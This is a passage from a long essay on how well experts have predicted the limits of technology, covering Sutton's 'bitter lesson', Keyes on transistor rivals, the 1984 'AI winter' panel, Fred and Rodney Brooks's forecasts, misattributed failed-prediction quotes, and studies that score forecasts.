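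The second doubt disappeared as other groups built similar networks. In the 2013 contest the vast majority of entries used them, and the winner's error rate was 11.7 percent. On the third doubt, Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing theory of why the training worked so reliably, but that the experimental evidence was compelling.

Malik and the anonymous reviewer were both sceptics, but Malik's scepticism was much more useful to an outsider. He said in advance what evidence would change his mind, which the reviewer did not do, and he chose datasets that his own side trusted. Someone who knew nothing about computer vision could therefore have waited for the contest results and learned from them.

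Malik's expectation was wrong, but he found out quickly because he had named a test. The test was incomplete because he gave no score or date, and a win by half a percentage point might have led to years of argument. Raising new doubts after a test has been passed can be a way of never conceding, but Malik's new doubts could be tested, and he helped carry out the most important experiment.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

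Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from cases like this one. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Researchers work as though the amount were fixed. They build in their own knowledge of the task, and in the short term this always helps.
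3. In the long run such knowledge stops bringing improvements, and it complicates a program in ways that make extra computing harder to use.
4. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning continue to improve as computing grows.
5. Therefore general methods based on search and learning eventually overtake methods based on human knowledge.

Besides vision and speech recognition, he cites chess, where a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same thing happened about twenty years later. If he is right, a researcher could see built-in knowledge help in every project of a career and, from that experience, wrongly predict which methods will work best over the next twenty years.

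Sutton chose cases in which general methods had won, so his cases cannot show how often such methods win. He also wrote "eventually" without giving a date by which the argument could be judged wrong.

Six days later Brooks replied, in *A Better Lesson*, that convolutional networks contain a great deal of human design. People built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he argued that making a network learn this would multiply the cost of training many times. The 2012 network shows how much this idea reduces the number of weights. Its first layer has 290,400 units, each of which takes its input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers. Units that detect the same pattern in different places share their weights, and there are 96 patterns, so the layer needs only 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights. If every unit had its own weight for every number in the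 picture, the layer would need about 44 billion.

Sutton had acknowledged that modern networks use convolution, but it does not fit his third premise well, because it is built-in knowledge that made extra computing easier to use. A commenter on Brooks's post usefully suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Histograms of edges discard information that a later stage might need, whereas convolution discards very little.

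Later work supported both men by showing that built-in knowledge of images was valuable when data were limited and became less so as data grew. In 2020 Google researchers cut pictures into patches and gave them to a transformer, which has much less of this knowledge than a convolutional network. The transformer did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million contest pictures, but as well or better when trained on about 300 million.

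Brooks also objected that learning moves the human work into designing networks and labelling pictures. He was right, and Li's group needed years and tens of thousands of paid helpers to label ImageNet. But labelling a picture "cat" requires no theory of how to recognise cats, which was what experts had found so hard. Sutton has since gone further in reducing the human role. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people.

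Brooks's last main objection was to Sutton's first premise. He pointed out that chips were improving more slowly and that the largest training runs already cost more than university departments could afford, and called this unsustainable. He was right about the universities, but AI companies kept increasing their computing power by buying many more chips, so progress did not depend only on each chip getting cheaper. Sutton's argument would fail if prices stopped falling and spending stopped growing.

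### Learned vision in 2026

The ImageNet contest stopped being a useful test years ago. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an error rate of about 5 percent for a trained person and 2.25 percent for the winning program in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification event. General AI models now answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, but they still make some elementary mistakes.

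*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of which include a picture. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. People answered 90.8 percent of a sample of the questions correctly, so the best models made fewer mistakes overall. But the models did worst on visual questions, where people tended to do best.

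Perception errors caused about 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent. These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong.

More reasoning does little to help a model that has misread a picture. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer each of four versions of a question correctly four times. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on this measure rose by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3.1 points in vision.

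Nobody has shown that hand-designed features would prevent these errors, and learned vision is still improving quickly. On the same strict measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5 percent in vision and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 percent.

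## Predictions of limits that held

Some practitioners predicted limits that held, although vision researchers were wrong about what neural networks could learn. An IBM physicist explained in 1985 why the proposed replacements for the transistor were unlikely to succeed. In 1984, AI researchers publicly debated whether inflated hopes for their field would end in a collapse. In 1986 Fred Brooks, a software engineer, predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would spread slowly.

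### Keyes on replacements for the transistor

A processor consists of switches that turn other switches on and off, and since the 1960s nearly all of these switches have been transistors. Robert Keyes joined IBM's research laboratory in 1960. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2012), he first managed a small group that worked at various times on novel devices, including superconducting ones. This work gave him practical experience with alternatives to the transistor.

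In October 1985 Keyes published an article in *Science* on what makes a good computer device. Spencer (1986), in *computer devices*, summarised his requirements for an online discussion group:

- Factories must be able to put thousands of the devices on one chip. The devices must therefore work even though no two are exactly alike and all of them change with age and temperature.
- The device must have high gain, meaning that it amplifies its input strongly.
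- Its output must not feed back into its input.
- It must accept several inputs, and its output must be able to drive several other devices.
- It must switch both on and off without a separate reset, and be able to turn a 1 into a 0.
- It must be fast and small, and use little power.

Gain matters because every circuit weakens the signals that pass through it. If each switch passes on 95 percent of what it receives, a 1 shrinks to 0.36 after 20 switches in a row, which is closer to 0 than to 1. A switch with high gain turns 0.95 back into 1, so the losses don't build up. Baran's digital switching stations restored telephone signals in the same way.

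Several of the rival devices added their inputs and compared the total with a threshold, as the units in Rosenblatt's perceptron did. To detect that three inputs are all on, such a device must distinguish a total of 3 from a total of 2. If each signal can be 20 percent too strong or too weak, three weak signals and two strong ones both add up to 2.4, and the device cannot distinguish them.

| Device | Attraction | Keyes's objections | Outcome |
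|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel diode | Very fast switching | Low gain, large variation, needs a separate reset | Never replaced transistors in logic |
| Josephson junction (a superconducting switch) | Fast, with little heat | Low gain, needs very precise manufacture, hard to cool in liquid helium | IBM abandoned its programme in 1983 |
| Gallium arsenide transistor | Faster than silicon | Hard to manufacture, and loses some of its speed advantage as it shrinks | Common in radio chips but not in processors |
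| Optical logic | Speed of light pulses | Low gain, large variation, usually switches one way only | Processors still compute with transistors |

Some of this was hindsight, since the tunnel diode and IBM's Josephson programme had already failed by 1985. Optical logic was a better test. In *The Long-lived Transistor*, Keyes (2009) recalls that the *New York Times* ran the headline "Light, Not Electricity, Key to New Computers" eleven days after his article. AT&T's laboratories built an optical computer in 1990, but general-purpose computers still do not use optical logic. Light carries data between computers very well, but that does not require one beam to switch another.

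Keyes also argued against optical logic because of the heat it would produce. Beams of light normally pass through each other, so making one control another takes a lot of energy, which becomes heat. *Thermal limitations in optical logic* (1969), which he wrote with an IBM colleague, used physical laws to estimate the minimum heat. Elements that give off more heat have to be further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. This delay offsets some of the speed that made light attractive.

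Resonant tunnelling devices, which use a quantum effect to switch quickly, were another test, because much of the work on them came after 1985. They too attracted large investments and failed. *Component variability as a limit in digital electronics* (2008) attributes the failures of these devices, the tunnel diode and the Josephson junction to their inability to tolerate differences between supposedly identical parts.

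Keyes set no deadline, but his scepticism has stood for 41 years for ordinary logic, though some quantum computers now rely on Josephson junctions. He also took into account that silicon transistors, the technology he was defending, were improving steadily because so many people were working on them. A new device would therefore have to beat the transistors of ten years later. The lithography experts of the 1970s, by contrast, had underestimated how much the established method could still improve.

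### The 1984 panel on an "AI winter"

In the early 1980s, companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human experts. The best-known was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its customers' computers. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed what would happen if these systems disappointed their buyers.

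Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the panel with a worst case for the next five years. Self-driving vehicles would fail, along with the Strategic Computing Initiative, the US military programme funding them, Japan's Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, and every start-up. Researchers would have to rename their projects to get money. He said some people called this an "AI winter". The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that he thought neither this scenario "nor even a milder version of it" was likely, although people sometimes cite the panel as a prediction of collapse. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* attributes the warning at the meeting to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel.

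Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic and had told a former student that doomsday was coming. He said large companies were setting up AI groups, often with people who had learned the subject from a book. He predicted that the groups would produce less than expected and that company presidents would then complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. He also worried that researchers were leaving science to build products.

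B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University gave a more technical reason for doubt. He said people had seen some working systems and concluded that 30,000 rules or faster machines were all that was still needed, but nobody had a good theory of how to organise and use so much knowledge. He expected only an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

Two panellists doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, thought customers would be satisfied if a fair share of projects worked. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies making AI machines and expert systems to fail, but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.

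The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main programming language of AI, collapsed in 1987. A year later the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. According to the Wikipedia article, expert systems declined slowly to a low point around 1993, and the Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared during the 1990s. Drew McDermott was therefore right that his worst case would not happen, but wrong to dismiss a milder version. Ohlander's prediction was correct for the companies but not for his own agency.

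Schank's broad warning was correct, although he gave no date and was only partly right about the causes. Lisp machines failed largely because ordinary workstations became fast enough to run the same programs for less money. Expert systems also became expensive to maintain as their rules multiplied, which fits Chandrasekaran's explanation better than Schank's.

Schank also admitted to a bad forecast of his own. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now thought even fifty might not be enough.

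### "No Silver Bullet"

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system in the 1960s. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He thought that a disciplined effort to combine many smaller innovations should produce a tenfold improvement.

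He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties come from working out what a program must do and how its parts fit together. Accidental ones come from expressing that design in a form a computer can run. If a is the accidental share of the work and a new tool removes all of it, then

gain in productivity = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

A tool that removes half the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths of it. This is Amdahl's formula with unlimited processors and essential work in place of the serial part. Brooks believed that the accidental share of the work was already well below nine-tenths, although he did not measure it.

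Fred Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part of building software would stay difficult. Large programs contain few repeated parts, so they get more complicated as they grow. They have to fit other systems and institutions whose rules are often arbitrary. Users keep wanting changes. Finally, no diagram can show a program's whole structure at once. The big advances of the past had not addressed these difficulties. High-level programming languages, for example, freed programmers from the details of the machine, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

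That figure makes the prediction look fairly safe. The most successful invention in the history of programming may not have produced a tenfold gain, so nothing was likely to produce one in the next ten years.

The prediction held to 1996. Object-oriented programming, which organises a program around units that combine data with the operations on them, was the technical idea Brooks had most hope for. It spread widely but did not multiply productivity by ten. Nobody measured productivity precisely enough to settle the matter, but a tenfold gain from one tool would have been hard to miss. The programmer Brad Cox wrote that he had founded a company on his disagreement with the main conclusion of Brooks's essay, but the company did not change how most people build software.

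Packaged software complicates Brooks's prediction. He wrote that using n copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by n. By that measure, a word processor with a million users is far more than a tenfold improvement. He also called the growth of the packaged software market the most profound long-term trend in software engineering, so his prediction makes sense only for the work of creating new software.

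AI coding tools have since undermined part of the argument. Brooks considered "automatic programming", in which a computer writes a program from a description of the problem. He knew of examples in narrow areas such as sorting, but found it hard to imagine how the technique could work for ordinary software. Language models now routinely write ordinary software from descriptions. They also do some of what he called essential work, such as proposing a design, testing it and finding its faults.

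In one of the first careful measurements, a trial by the research organisation METR in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The tools have since improved a great deal. By late 2026 AI agents could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so for some jobs the productivity gain is already well over tenfold.

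For large systems, how much AI can speed up development depends on how much work people still have to do. If deciding what to build and checking the result still take a fifth of the original time, the project can be at most five times faster, however quickly the AI does everything else. Brooks thought deciding what to build was the hardest part, because clients do not know what they want until they have tried a few versions. But AI tools make trial versions easier to build, and he had recommended these as one of the few ways to reduce the essential difficulty of software.

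His prediction only covered the period up to 1996, so later events can't refute it. Anyone who uses the same argument against AI tools needs a new estimate of the share of the work that only people can do, and should expect that share to change.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years when he published his predictions on 1 January 2018. He mostly forecast how fast research, publicity and large-scale use would each move, three things he thinks people often confuse. He nearly added that Bitcoin, which had been over $12,000 the day before, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about that market.

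| Prediction for the United States | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Reached in 2026, if services with remote helpers count |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | About 15 service areas by late October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco by 2024, if services with remote helpers count |
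| Electric cars reach 30 percent of car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5 percent in 2025 |

His predictions did much better than the car industry's. His January 2026 scorecard lists twenty predictions that executives made around 2017 about self-driving cars. The deadlines for eighteen had passed, and by his count none of those had come true. He chose the list and judged it strictly, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

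He was most clearly too pessimistic about San Francisco, where Waymo offered a service very like the one in the third row eight years before his earliest date. Brooks does not count this as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He has a point if the prediction is read narrowly, since "driverless" meant no human help in 2018. But he was wrong on a broader reading, because his prediction would have led a listener to expect that nobody in San Francisco could hail a car with an empty driver's seat and choose where to go before 2032.

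He also seems to have overestimated how much help the cars need. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed a remote human gave commands every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state regulator data showing that Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times from July to September, or about once every 200 miles. The figure may leave out help that cars received without stopping. The help still matters. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars sent requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights, and the staff couldn't answer fast enough, so the waiting cars blocked junctions.

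Driverless taxis have spread faster in 2026 than Brooks expected in January, when he thought Waymo would probably go from five cities to ten. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it had reached 14 by September. The forecasting firm FutureSearch puts the number at 15 by late October in *waymo weekly paid rides q4 2026* (2026). Some of these services began with selected customers, but Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) on 14 October that anyone could use those in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. In September the company completed 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

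Brooks reached his early verdict on the 50-city prediction because he thought Waymo could not grow fivefold in 2027, but from 15 cities it would need to grow a little over threefold to reach 50. The count also treats a whole region as one city, so a count of individual cities would be higher. Waymo's San Francisco service, for example, extends to San Jose, another of the 100 biggest US cities. The prediction will probably still hold, because Waymo's growth has had setbacks. FutureSearch reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November and that the company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

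Many of his other errors were too optimistic, although readers in 2018 thought him a pessimist. He now considers his date for electric cars far too early. He hoped that by 2025 a laboratory robot could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but says he has seen nothing like it. He also expected more progress on robots that help old people wash and get out of bed. He phrased most of these predictions as "no earlier than", so they count as correct in the official score.

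### Optimistic forecasts by builders

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published four predictions for the next ten years. They had recently built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, so they knew more about AI than almost anyone else. They predicted that:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
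- a computer would write music that critics judged to have considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

None of these had happened by 1968. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years late. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Most theories in psychology still do not take the form of programs.

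Simon and Newell were largely right about what computers would eventually do, but badly wrong about when. Two years later, Bar-Hillel made the reverse mistake by predicting that machine translation would always be poor. It stayed poor for decades but eventually improved. Simon and Newell had seen a program go from an idea to working proofs in about a year, but they could infer little from that about how much harder chess would be. Schank made the same kind of mistake in the 1970s, as Hinton later did about radiology.

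### What the accurate predictions had in common

Keyes, Schank and both Brookses each named an obstacle, but so did Metcalfe when he wrongly predicted that the internet would collapse. Internet companies could remove his main obstacle by buying more capacity. Keyes's obstacles were much harder to remove with money, as companies had already found by spending heavily on Josephson junctions. Money could not easily remove Fred Brooks's obstacle either, because hiring more programmers does not settle what a program should do. Anyone judging a pessimistic prediction can therefore ask whether people have already tried to pay for a solution, and what happened.

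Only Fred Brooks and Rodney Brooks put dates on their predictions. Without its ten-year limit, Fred Brooks's prediction would now be in serious doubt, because his reasoning about what computers could not do has become much weaker since 1986.

Keyes made the most use of comparing new technologies with competitors that were also improving. The same comparison would have helped anyone judging Lisp machines in 1984, because those machines had to stay ahead of ordinary computers that were getting faster every year. The comparison matters less when the competitor improves slowly. For example, human drivers are not getting much better, so any steady improvement in driverless taxis narrows the gap.

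None of the four predicted that a technology would stop improving. Keyes argued that certain devices would not displace the transistor, and Schank predicted that customers would be disappointed. Fred Brooks expected steady progress without a sudden leap, and Rodney Brooks expected driverless cars to arrive late. Their success therefore only weakly supports the much stronger claim that language models are about to stop improving.

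## What collections of failed predictions leave out

Few people quote Keyes's doubts about optical logic, although they have held for 41 years. Famous wrong predictions appear in books, slide shows and web pages, and people often cite them as evidence that experts judge limits badly. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a forum post, suggests reading lists of failed negative predictions to counter excessive pessimism. Such lists prove that experts sometimes make serious mistakes, but they can't show how often, because they leave out correct predictions like Keyes's.

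### Why a list cannot give a rate

Suppose practitioners make 100 limit claims, of which 70 come true and 30 fail, and people repeat only the failures. A reader then sees 30 failures and no successes, and may conclude that practitioners are nearly always wrong. In fact they were right more than twice as often as they were wrong. Very different records could produce the same list:

| Limit claims made | Came true | Failed | Failure rate | What the reader sees |
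|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 75 percent | 30 failures |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 percent | 30 failures |
| 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 3 percent | 30 failures |

A collection that includes a few successes is almost as misleading as one that includes none. If people repeat half of the failures in the second row and one in fifty of the successes, the reader sees 15 failures and one or two successes, so about nine-tenths of those claims are wrong.

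Lists also tend to feature technologies that succeeded, such as aircraft, telephones and computers, because readers recognise them. Any prediction that one of these would fail was therefore wrong. People who correctly doubted a device that failed rarely appear, because hardly anyone remembers the device.

Some entries in these collections don't claim a limit. The University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers* includes a 1949 sentence from *Popular Mechanics* about computers that might weigh "only 1.5 tons". The magazine was comparing them with a 30-ton machine, so it was predicting that computers could become 20 times lighter, though this was far too cautious. The same list includes an IBM engineer's question about what the microchip was good for.

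### Watson's five computers and Olsen's home computer

Many of the quotations are also doubtful. According to *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005), the journalist Kevin Maney checked about half a dozen of the technology industry's favourites and found only one genuine.

The best-known failed prediction is attributed to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, who supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Maney, who wrote a biography of Watson, found no speech, document or article of the time that contains the remark. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, gives IBM's explanation that the quotation comes from what Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders in April 1953. He said that IBM had shown the plans for its 701 computer to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. If IBM is right, people later retold a report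 of unexpectedly high demand as an expert's prediction that there would be almost none.

Some experts did hold the view people attribute to Watson. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a *Business Week* report that in 1950 most people thought eight or ten computers would satisfy everyone. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote that one machine might well be enough for the whole country. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician with long experience of calculating machines, reportedly said in about 1951 that three computers then under construction could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Hartree seems to have been thinking of the calculations scientists already did, and did not foresee that cheaper computing would create new uses.

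It is harder to settle whether Ken Olsen, head of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, told a meeting in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". Shapiro could find no record of this from around that year. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found that a 1984 book, *The Experts Speak*, had popularized the quote. The book's source was David Ahl, who supplied the quote in 1982 and had once proposed a personal computer to Digital without winning Olsen's support. A magazine account, also based on Ahl's memory, has Olsen saying much the same thing at the company meeting about Ahl's plan.

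In 2000 Olsen called the quotation ridiculous, since he'd had computers at home and his wife had played Scrabble on them. He said he had objected to a computer that would run the household, for instance by tracking what people took from the refrigerator. Snopes also considers the quotation misleading out of context. But Olsen was defending his reputation more than twenty years later, so his account calls for as much caution as Ahl's.

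O'Toole also found a more informative remark, though only in a search excerpt that still needed checking against the printed page. In about 1983 *Business Week* quoted Olsen as predicting that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because users wanted to share files. Olsen built and sold a rival machine, the minicomputer, which several people used at once. He was right that office workers wanted to share files, but they didn't need a minicomputer to do it, because networks such as Metcalfe's Ethernet soon connected personal computers to each other.

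### Stoll's article, claim by claim

Clifford Stoll's article about the internet is genuine. *Newsweek* published it in February 1995 under the headline "The Internet? Bah!", and The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints it. Stoll was an astrophysicist who had used computer networks for two decades and had once caught a hacker. In the article he mostly ridiculed other people's promises, so scoring him means counting the promises he ridiculed as ones he predicted would not come true.

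| Stoll's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper. | Wrong | Most readers now get their news online, though printed papers survive. |
| No CD-ROM can replace a competent teacher. | Right | Schools still depend on teachers. |
| No computer network will change how government works. | Wrong | People file taxes and apply for benefits online. |
| Networks will not make government more democratic. | Unresolved | He named no measure. |
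| People will not soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. | Wrong for printed books | Amazon opened in 1995. |
| Telecommuting will not catch on. | Wrong | It became common, though slowly. |
| Shopping, air tickets and restaurant bookings will not move online. | Wrong | All three did. |
| Shops will not become obsolete. | Right | They still make most retail sales. |
| Online chat is a poor substitute for meeting friends. | No verdict | It is an opinion about the present. |

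He was wrong on five claims and right on two. Some of the errors became obvious within months. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) points out that Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of 1995. Whether he was right about books depends on what he meant. If he doubted that people would soon buy electronic books, he was right for about a decade, because few did before Amazon released its Kindle reader in 2007.

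Stoll's evidence was mostly about how little people used the internet in early 1995. His local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. When a candidate for county office put every position paper online, fewer than 30 voters logged in. Stoll spent 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar without finding it. These observations may have been accurate, but none measured how fast the internet was changing. A much better search engine, AltaVista, arrived that December. He also thought online business could not work without salespeople, but shoppers managed well enough with searchable catalogues and other customers' reviews.

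Elhefnawy (2022), in *A Generation On*, argues that people might remember Stoll as unusually clear-sighted if he had claimed only that the web would not be nirvana, as a later version of the headline put it. Stoll has said he was trying to counter widespread commentary that the internet would solve everyone's problems, and he has admitted he was wrong.

Retelling has made Stoll's article look more mistaken than it was. In its introduction, The Hustle says Stoll predicted that hardware and software would "top out in the mid-90s" and that the internet would die after 1996. Neither prediction is in the article. The first would have been a clear prediction of a limit.

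### Clarke's law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a rule from cases like these in a 1962 chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). He wrote that when a "distinguished but elderly scientist" calls something possible, the scientist is almost certainly right, but when he calls it impossible, he "is very probably wrong". Clarke half-jokingly defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty.

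Arthur C. Clarke claimed that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably" wrong. His evidence was a list of failed predictions in the preceding chapter, which appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). He wrote there that it was instructive to see where prophets had succeeded and "even more instructive to see where they have failed". He mentioned perpetual motion as a real absurdity, but he did not count the scientists who had correctly called something impossible, or compare older scientists with younger ones. Without both comparisons, his cases cannot support "very probably" or show that age has anything to do with it.

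These collections do show how particular arguments went wrong. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but as with the lithography limit, the error was in the values he put into the calculation. He assumed a wasteful route and acceleration so weak that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity at low altitude.

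Several of Clarke's pessimists were astronomers judging aircraft or rockets, while builders such as Robert Goddard had already published better calculations. These cases support asking builders more than they support ignoring old scientists. The main exception is Ernest Rutherford, who was judging his own field. He did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, yet he mocked the idea of using atomic energy. The first nuclear chain reaction took place five years after his death.

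One prediction that Clarke listed as a failure was arguably correct. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket would be "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a missile that far in 1957, and early missiles of that range were not very accurate.

### Studies that count

A better test is to collect predictions without knowing which came true, and then score them all. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the whole list. The panel had eight members, according to Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright. They rated fewer than half of the forecasts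 good and timely. They judged about 80 percent correct in computing and communications, but fewer than half in every other field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly argued that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to arrive, so their list contains no claims about limits. But reversing each forecast gives a rough test of scepticism. A sceptic who said "not by 2000" of every item would have been right more than half the time overall, but only about one time in five for the computing items. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single list, but it is better than any number of selected quotations.

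Fye and colleagues (2013) also graded past technology forecasts against what happened, and found that only two of the nine attributes they tested, method and time horizon, affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used numerical methods rather than judgement, and when they covered shorter periods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best for predicting when. Wrong dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so forecasters had no general tendency to underestimate the pace of change. This result is little evidence about people who thought a technology would never work, because they gave no date to check.

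A 2004 paper by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho compares predictions about computers published from the mid-1940s to 1964 with how the market developed. The IT History Society summarises it in *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*. Experts expected too little before 1950, were wildly optimistic for most of the 1950s, and became realistic from about 1958. Sales rose so quickly that many of the optimists turned out to be right. The famous pessimism about computers therefore lasted only a few years, when hardly anyone had used one. However, the study covers expectations about the market and does not give a success rate for claims about computers' limits.

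*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to studying claims about limits. It compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes and counted a prediction as a success if it had come true or was coming true. Fewer than half succeeded. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change, which is hard to reconcile with Clarke's law. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. But Wise's category of no-change predictions does not separate claims that a technology cannot improve, such as a claim that electric lighting has reached its limit, from claims that an existing technology, such as gas lighting, will remain common.

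The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed futurists from Wikipedia's list whose predictions were old enough to check. Of those with enough clear predictions to score, he rated Michio Kaku 3 percent accurate, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. An admirer of Kurzweil had counted 127 of 147 predictions (86 percent) as correct or nearly so. Luu checked the same list and got 7 percent, so a score can depend more on who checks the predictions than on who made them.

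Luu also looked at people he remembered as good predictors, and warned that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge at 50 percent and credited him with deep knowledge of his field. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions. Caplan's record shows that sceptics can be accurate when they choose their bets, but not how often sceptics are right in general.

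### Hindsight

Even a complete collection would be hard to judge fairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once we know it happened. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Those not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent on average when asked how likely it had been, given the facts in the account. Students told that the Gurkhas had won, or that neither side had, also rated the outcome they had read as more likely than those not told the outcome did.

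In a second experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the bias remained. Readers who know that aircraft fly will therefore tend to think any sensible person at the time would have seen that the arguments against flight were bad. The bias also affects memory. Clarke complained that people who had called space flight impossible quickly began saying they had always expected it, and some of them may have believed this.

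### What a fair sample would need

To find the base rate, meaning how often claims about limits come true, a researcher must choose where to look before knowing the results. They could collect every such claim from ten years of several technical journals and the discussions at the main conferences, including dull claims about forgotten technologies. Each entry would need the speaker's role at the time as well as the details needed to score any prediction. Elon University's database of internet predictions already records much of this. Its entry for Stoll gives his background, his exact words, and the date and place of publication, but not whether he was right.

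At least two scorers should judge each claim separately, without knowing who made it. They should also score optimistic claims from the same pages, because a 70 percent success rate for predicted limits is hard to interpret without the optimists' rate for comparison. Testing whether experience helps also requires claims about the same technologies from inexperienced people.

The size of a collection also affects how precisely it can measure accuracy. If 70 of 100 independent claims come true, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. But claims about one technology tend to be right or wrong together. Fifty researchers who said in 1975 that neural networks were a dead end would be much closer to one test than to fifty. If the 100 claims concern only ten technologies, and the claims about each one are all right or all wrong, the margin grows to about 28 points, so the true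 rate could be anywhere from roughly 40 percent to almost 100.

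## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Since 2016, several organisations have asked large groups for forecasts about AI. Their records include accurate forecasts as well as wrong ones, unlike lists of famous errors. Most of the forecasts are dates or probabilities rather than claims about limits. But someone who expects a result in 2054 is also predicting that it probably won't come in the next few years, and that prediction can be scored.

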